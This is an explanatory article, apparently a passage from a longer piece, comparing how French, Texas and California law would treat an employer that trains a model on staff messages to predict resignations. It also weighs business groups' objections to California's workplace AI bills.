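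In California, larger businesses must tell employees what kinds of personal data they collect and why, and must let employees see inferences about themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires employers to state in the advance notice of a mass layoff if AI wholly or substantially caused it, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Another new law generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

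### The same model in France and the United States

Suppose a company of 1,000 people replaces the names in its message logs with codes, keeps the key and trains a model to predict who will resign within six months. The company then matches the scores to names and shows them to managers, who use them when deciding on promotions and layoffs. The table compares the laws that would apply to this company in France, Texas and California as of December 2026.

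| Question | France | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it analyze the logs? | Only if this is necessary and proportionate, and after consulting the staff committee | Generally yes | Generally yes |
| Must it tell employees? | Yes, including the purpose | No general duty | Yes, for larger businesses |
| Does any law specifically ban predicting resignation? | No | No | No |
| Can an employee see her score? | Generally yes | No general right | Generally yes, at larger businesses |
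| May it dismiss someone because of the score? | Almost certainly not | Usually yes | Usually yes; from July 2027 a person must corroborate the decision |

The French company can't avoid the GDPR by replacing names with codes, because it has the key that links them. It would probably need an impact assessment, since the model scores people who can't easily object. It would also have to explain why it needs individual scores when it could survey staff or compare turnover between teams. If managers would deny a promotion to an employee because of a high score, the company would find it hard to argue that its interests outweighed the employee's.

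In its *Nikon* ruling of 2001, France's highest civil court held that an employer can't read employees' personal messages on a work computer, even if the employer has banned personal use. Later rulings let employers presume that a message is professional unless the employee has marked it as personal. A model used to read employees' messages automatically would need some way to exclude the personal ones.

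However, French law doesn't ban the prediction itself. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition wouldn't apply unless the model used data such as voices or typing rhythm, and its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms. Joan's French counterpart is well protected against dismissal, which requires a real and serious reason. She has less protection against being passed over for promotion, because her manager can give another explanation and she may never think to ask for her score.

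The Texas company needs to do much less. If its staff have accepted a monitoring policy, the federal statute is unlikely to stop it from analyzing messages on its own servers. The state's general privacy law doesn't cover employees. Most US employment is "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a mistaken belief that they plan to resign.

Federal law still limits the company in two ways. The company may not discriminate on grounds such as sex, pregnancy, religion or disability. If the model gave Joan a high score because she had read about parental leave, acting on it could be pregnancy discrimination. The company also may not punish employees for acting together. Messages complaining about pay may well predict resignation, but labor law often protects group discussions of pay. In either case, employees would have to discover the score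 and show what produced it, though they have no general right to see it.

California employees could probably see the score if their employer is large enough for the state's privacy law to apply. From July 2027, a person would have to corroborate a dismissal based primarily on the score. For promotions, employees would depend on the separate privacy rules, which would not apply if a manager were genuinely involved in the decision. Senate Bill 947 had included a ban that would have covered this case directly, but legislators removed it after June.

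### Employers' objections to further rules

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Senate Bill 947. They argued that it covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software, that any mistake could lead to costly litigation, and that it would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias. Newsom had raised a similar objection when he vetoed its predecessor, Senate Bill 7, in October 2025. He wrote that Senate Bill 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools, and that its limits on customer ratings would make it harder to reward good employees.

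The objection about low-risk tools was fair against the 2025 bill, which would have required employers to give notice before using many automated systems. It is weaker against the final law, which requires an employer to notify an employee only after relying primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss her. The business groups were also responding to a version with broader bans and a duty to investigate independently. Small employers still have reason to worry about litigation, because the law doesn't define relying "primarily" on a system and puts the burden of proof on them.

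The argument about bias is harder to settle. An automated system can apply one standard to everyone, which managers often fail to do. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study of 47 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior or outcomes, which found that the tools frequently fell well short of their claimed benefits. The study's researchers wanted developers and users to be required to show that such tools aren't harmful. That requirement would suit tools that predict resignations, because a company with past records can test its model before anyone acts on a score.

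Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those said they let it decide without human input. Like the polls on monitoring, the survey shows that the practice exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

Employers also point out that some monitoring is compulsory. US brokerage firms, for example, must keep their employees' business communications and review some of them for misconduct. A general ban on collecting messages would conflict with these duties. The objection is weaker against limits on inference, since a firm can search its traders' messages for signs of fraud without using them to predict who will resign.
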